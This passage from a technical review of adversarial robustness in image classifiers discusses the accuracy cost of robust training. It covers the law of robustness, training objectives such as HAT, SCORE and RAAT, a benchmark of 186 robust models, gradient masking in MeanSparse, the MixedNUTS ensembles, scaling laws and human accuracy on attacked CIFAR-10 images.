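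$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. With p = n and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, this is about 55. With p = nd it is 1.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, which makes the output of a smooth function nearly constant over most inputs. The probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

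For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke guess an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which implies that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, networks became robust with between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks of the time had 100 million to one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative.

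The law also applies only if the labels are noisy and the network fits that noise, so it would not apply if training stopped before then. If every image has one clear label and the classes are well separated, as Yang and colleagues suggest, a smooth classifier may need far fewer parameters.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without the concentration property, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to other settings, such as data in which successive examples depend on each other. The 2026 paper also restates the original law with explicit constants, including a factor of at most 1/512. With these constants, the guaranteed minimum for L is below 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 network with ten million parameters, even if the logarithms are ignored and the data's concentration constant is 1. The law is therefore useful for predicting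 how the required size grows, but not how large a particular network must be.

### What the training objective asks for

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a poorly chosen training objective. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), limits this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples. *HALO* (2025) describes each helper example as x + 2δ, where δ is the perturbation found by the attack, and its label as whatever an ordinary network predicts for x + δ. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, a helper can be up to 16/255 from the original image, and training on it discourages the network from pushing the boundary beyond that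 distance.

A person would usually still recognise the object at 16/255, so HAT in effect gives up robustness beyond the perturbation budget to gain clean accuracy. Wide margins reduce accuracy in the networks that adversarial training finds, but they do not have to, since the distance-based classifier has a wide margin and makes no errors.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the usual robust loss itself. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for an image x, and q the network's estimate. The usual loss, and their replacement, SCORE, are

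$$\text{usual: } \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big), \qquad \text{SCORE: } \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big),$$

where x′ ranges over the allowed perturbations of x. Suppose that the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one image and 0.6 at another within the budget. The usual loss asks for 0.9 at both because of the first image, and for 0.6 at both because of the second. The network has to compromise, and its probabilities come out too flat. Even a network that knew the true probabilities would be penalised. SCORE asks for 0.9 at the first image and 0.6 at the second, so the true probabilities are the best solution.

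SCORE is hard to minimise directly because nobody knows how the true probabilities change around an image. But Pang and colleagues prove that if a distance metric replaces the KL divergence, SCORE exceeds the usual loss by at most a constant C. This constant is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. Training can therefore minimise the usual loss, but pushing it below C makes the network too smooth.

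In practice, replacing the KL divergence with the squared error worked better than replacing it with a plain distance. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the squared error and a cap on the loss together raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.5% to 83.8% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. In a larger network trained with a million generated images, lowering β from 6 to 3 while using the squared error raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 61%.

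The new definition changes the training loss but not the measure of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget, and in that case SCORE and the usual measure count the same errors. If labels are also nearly certain around real images, C is close to zero and the two losses hardly differ. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the squared error itself, because the KL divergence can concentrate training on the images the network handles worst. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that a trade-off can remain when data are limited.

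### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, study the training images closest to the decision boundary. These boundary samples are images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. When they reduced the perturbations applied to these images during adversarial training, robust accuracy barely changed, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations applied to the other images badly damaged robustness.

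They interpret this as a misalignment between inputs and features. Adversarial training pushes a network to treat an image and its perturbed versions as identical, and near the boundary this complicates the boundary without adding robustness. Under their alternative, features may change as long as the label doesn't, and should do so in proportion to the perturbation. If h(x) is a layer's features and Δ is the full perturbation, then for any μ between 0 and 1,

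$$h(x + \mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x + \Delta) - h(x)\big).$$

This condition does not guarantee robustness, because even an easily fooled linear classifier meets it perfectly.

The training method, RAAT, doesn't rely on that condition alone. It is a form of adversarial training that uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for boundary samples and adds a consistency term. To compute this term, it creates two altered versions of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. The network is trained so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. This also penalises changes in the prediction under attack. A variant, RAAT++, uses the losses of MART, a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on images the network tends to misclassify. Another baseline, Cons-AT, trains the network to make matching predictions on attacked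 versions of the same image.

The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Clean, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Clean, wide ResNet | AutoAttack, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% | 82.8% | 50.9% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |
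| RAAT++ | 79.7% | 47.5% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

On the smaller network, RAAT improved clean accuracy by 0.8 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points compared with PGD adversarial training. On the larger network, it improved accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.8 points with no change in clean accuracy. RAAT outperformed Cons-AT by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on the smaller network, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

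On CIFAR-100, RAAT scored 58.5% on clean images and 25.7% under AutoAttack, while HAT's published figures were 59.2% and 23.8%. When Wang and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, CIFAR-10 clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. These improvements are real but small. Even RAAT's 87.5% on the larger network is more than six points below the 93.8% that Yang and colleagues got from ordinary training.

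## The measured accuracy cost in 186 robust models

Papers on robust training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of an ordinary network on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. On average, the robust models were less accurate on every dataset, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which ordinary models they are compared with.

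### Choosing an ordinary network

Most of Bunzel's reference points come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. They include the best ordinary model on each dataset, the median one, and the best one available in the year the robust model appeared. Another reference is the same architecture with ordinary training. The gaps below are the robust models' clean accuracy minus the reference, averaged over all the models and given in percentage points:

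| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
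| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the gap to the best ordinary model is almost twice the gap to the median, because the ordinary models' accuracies range from 38.1% to 91.0%. The best model, CoCa, learned from billions of images and captions, so the larger gap reflects its data and design as well as the accuracy lost to robustness. Bunzel also calculated references without models that used extra data, but this filter relies on the website's labels and did not remove CoCa. Matching models by year changes little, because the CIFAR-10 record was already 99.37% in 2019 and has been 99.50% since 2020.

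The averages also include many old and weak defences. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, compared with an average gap of 12.0 points for all the robust models on that track. For the top ten on the other three tracks, the gap is 5.7 points (CIFAR-10 in ℓ2), 21.2 points (CIFAR-100) and 13.1 points (ImageNet).

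### Problems with the matched baselines

Comparing a robust model with a standard model of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the accuracy lost to robust training, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 models. For 94 others he used the published accuracy of a related architecture, and two had no match.

The most important substitute is WideResNet-40-8, which stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, a network with 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in a basic ResNet. WideResNet-40-8 scored 95.34% on CIFAR-10, which is a low baseline, since WideResNet-28-10 scored 96.0%.

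Bunzel's CIFAR-100 figures seem to contain an error. The most robust model, with 75.13% accuracy, is listed as 20.21 points below its substitute. That implies an accuracy of 95.34% for the substitute, which is exactly the CIFAR-10 figure. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The same mistake probably affects other networks of this architecture, so the 14.0-point average from exact matches is more trustworthy than the headline 17.5, although it covers only ten models.

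Bunzel reports two models that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and 0.39 on ImageNet. His text contains a third, ahead by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2. Both CIFAR-10 exceptions depend on substitute baselines, and both models would fall below the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10. The ImageNet exception has an exactly matched baseline, but Bunzel deliberately used accuracies from the original training recipes. Newer recipes often do better, which could easily account for the 0.39-point margin.

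Training the same architecture both ways is more informative. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of transformer. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%, and adversarial training gave accuracies about 10 points lower. This drop is close to Bunzel's 8.5-point average, so the ImageNet figure looks about right.

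These gaps don't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy, because they describe only existing methods, which may share a weakness such as too little training data. Bunzel cites a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as showing that the trade-off is inherent, but the theorem is about artificial data, and leaderboard results can't show whether natural images resemble that data.

The gaps also apply only to the budgets tested. The gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller in ℓ2 at least partly because the attack is weaker. Robust accuracy falls as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network trained with PGD had 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255 and 22.3% at 16/255.

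### MeanSparse: a record that did not last

The most robust model on each of Bunzel's four tracks uses MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MeanSparse network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

If an activation is within a set threshold of its average value, MeanSparse replaces it with that average, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, with an average of 1 and a threshold of 0.2, activations of 0.9 and 1.15 both become 1, while 1.5 stays at 1.5. The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to accuracy but help carry an adversarial perturbation through the network.

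The threshold can remove a small change in an activation, but it can also enlarge one. Raising an activation from 1.15 to 1.25 crosses the threshold and raises the output from 1 to 1.25. Below the threshold the output is constant, so its gradient is zero, which is one of the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which uses the real operator in the forward pass and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient.

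RobustBench lists the result of a BPDA attack alongside the AutoAttack score. The CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under BPDA. The same network without MeanSparse has 73.71%, so MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.6 points came from masking. The leaderboard now ranks the MeanSparse version second. On CIFAR-100, the MeanSparse network's accuracy also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the network it was built on.

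Bunzel used the AutoAttack scores, so his robust accuracies for these networks are too high, but his clean accuracy gaps are unaffected. The leading ImageNet model, with 78.8% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, uses the same operator, so its robust accuracy may also be too high.

### MixedNUTS: combining two networks

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines a robust network with an ordinary one, without training either any further. The method relies on a tendency of robust networks to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. If the robust network has low confidence on a clean image, the ordinary network can correct its prediction. The ordinary network is nearly always wrong under attack, but it can't override a confident prediction from the robust network.

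The combined score for class i is

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x),$$

where h is the robust network's list of probabilities, and g is 1 for the ordinary network's chosen class and 0 for every other. The robust network is sure to prevail if its highest probability exceeds its second highest by more than (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.75, that threshold is one third. Suppose the ordinary network predicts "cat", while the robust network gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The scores are 0.375 for "dog" and 0.25 + 0.225 = 0.475 for "cat", so "cat" wins. If the robust network gives "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, "dog" wins by 0.6 to 0.325.

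Bai and colleagues first transform the robust network's logits to separate confident from unsure predictions more clearly. They standardise the logits, push the low ones towards zero and raise the rest to a power. They then search for the three transformation parameters that give the highest clean accuracy while keeping about 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack (99% on ImageNet). On CIFAR-10 the search gave an α of 0.999, because the transformation makes the class probabilities almost equal when the robust network is unsure. With this α, the robust network needs a lead of only 0.001 to prevail.

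| Dataset | Ordinary network, clean | Robust network, clean | Robust network, AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 42.67% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

All three ordinary networks score 0% under AutoAttack. The largest improvement is on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

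Turning the ordinary network's output into ones and zeros removes its gradient, so this defence could also have masked its weaknesses. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the gradient attacks a smooth copy of the combined network. When they left the robust network's transformation fully in the gradient path, CIFAR-100 accuracy under attack appeared to be 42.97%, and the black-box part of AutoAttack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. When they let the gradient mostly bypass the transformation, accuracy fell to 41.80% and the black-box attack found no additional vulnerable images. These checks make the result more credible than the original MeanSparse scores.

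Among the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, adaptive smoothing (Bai, 2023, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*) comes closest to the best ordinary model in clean accuracy. It reaches 95.23%, which is 4.27 points behind. Bunzel attributes that gap to MixedNUTS, which is 4.31 points behind. Both methods mix two networks, but adaptive smoothing trains a third to help set the balance. MixedNUTS does have the smallest gap on ImageNet, 9.5 points.

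Matching these hybrids to baselines by architecture makes little sense. Adaptive smoothing's accuracy is only 0.11 percentage points below its CIFAR-10 baseline, but the ordinary network inside it scores 98.5% by itself.

Some of MixedNUTS's gain in clean accuracy comes from extra data, because its ordinary networks were trained on larger image collections. But in a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Bai and colleagues combined two networks with the same architecture, one trained with TRADES at β = 6 and the other with ordinary training (β = 0). The combination balanced accuracy and robustness better than single TRADES networks with intermediate values of β. A single TRADES network as large as the combination did no better than the smaller ones, though its training schedule may not have suited its size. Part of the usual loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from requiring one network to be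 both accurate and robust.

The method takes more computation than its robust network alone, since the CIFAR-10 version has 500 million parameters and the robust network has 267 million. It needs only the predicted label from the ordinary network, so any classifier could replace that network, including a large vision-language model.

### More images and larger networks

Over the longer term, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The network from Mądry's group that Croce and Hein tested had 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best network in 2024 had 93.7% and 73.7%.

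Much of this came from generated images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can produce millions of images in the style of CIFAR-10, and training on them helps robustness carry over to new images. An older copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query* includes an 18-layer ResNet from 2021, trained with 100 million generated images. It had 87.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 81.5% and 49.1% for the TRADES network of similar size that Pang and colleagues trained without such images.

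RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, and Bunzel's matched baselines mostly come from ordinary networks trained without such images. The experiments with unlabelled images showed that more data raises ordinary accuracy as well as robustness, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost to robustness.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much networks gain from size, the number of images and image quality. They adversarially trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the results with

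$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on image quality, measured by FID, a score for how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (0 is a perfect match).

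For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer training images. According to the formula, the two should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, so with 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, more of the computation should go into the network, because additional images help less.

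By this standard, the previous record network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point above the old record. Their largest network used 300 million different generated images and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy, so real training images were hardly necessary once the diffusion model had learned from them.

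### A ceiling near 90%, for networks and people

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. Those 10³⁰ operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

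This estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, and it assumes image quality that no generator in the study achieved. A better algorithm or architecture could have a different ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for both. But the estimate suggests that scaling up the current method is an impractical way to close the gap.

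AutoAttack had fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. To see whether people would do better, three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and got about 64% right on average. Their overall accuracy would be 90.5% if they also labelled every other attacked image correctly. GPT-4 got 44% of the 2,629 right, or 85.3% overall on the same assumption.

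The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer showed their labelled class clearly. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Removing all 727 raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy is suggestive, but both figures are rough. The human estimate comes from three people who worked on the project, and it depends on which network the images were altered to fool. Perturbations made against an ordinary network rarely look like anything to a person, but fooling a robust network can require changing what the picture seems to show. No one attacked the people directly, so 90.5% is not their robust accuracy in the usual sense.

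Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees in a CIFAR-10 picture. Yang and colleagues' distances don't rule out such alterations, because they measured only distances between images in the datasets, which contain no attacked images. The 727 images also don't show that robustness must lower clean accuracy. If a classifier agreed with people on every clean and attacked image, its robustness score would fall when an attack changed what people saw, but its clean accuracy would not.

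### Results since 2024

The 2024 network was still first in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. This could mean that fewer groups are submitting models, although *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls RobustBench the reference benchmark.

Several recent methods aim to improve smaller networks or reduce the compute needed for training, rather than set records. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that learns to weaken the activations an attack exploits. In an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 47.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 84.4%. The gain was 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, compared with 3 under AutoAttack. This gap suggests that the module partly masks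 the gradient, even though its designers chose smooth operations to avoid this.

Large pretrained networks also lose accuracy when they are trained for robustness. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. About two thirds of the training signal went to 5% of its parameters. Setting those parameters to zero cut accuracy under attack to 3.7%, compared with 39.5% when a random 5% were set to zero.

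The proposed method updates only the parameters with the strongest signal and keeps the rest at their pretrained values. On this transformer, it produced a more robust model than updating all the parameters did, under all four attacks tested, including AutoAttack. Updating fewer parameters reduces the memory needed for adversarial training, but each step still requires generating adversarial examples and computing the full gradient.
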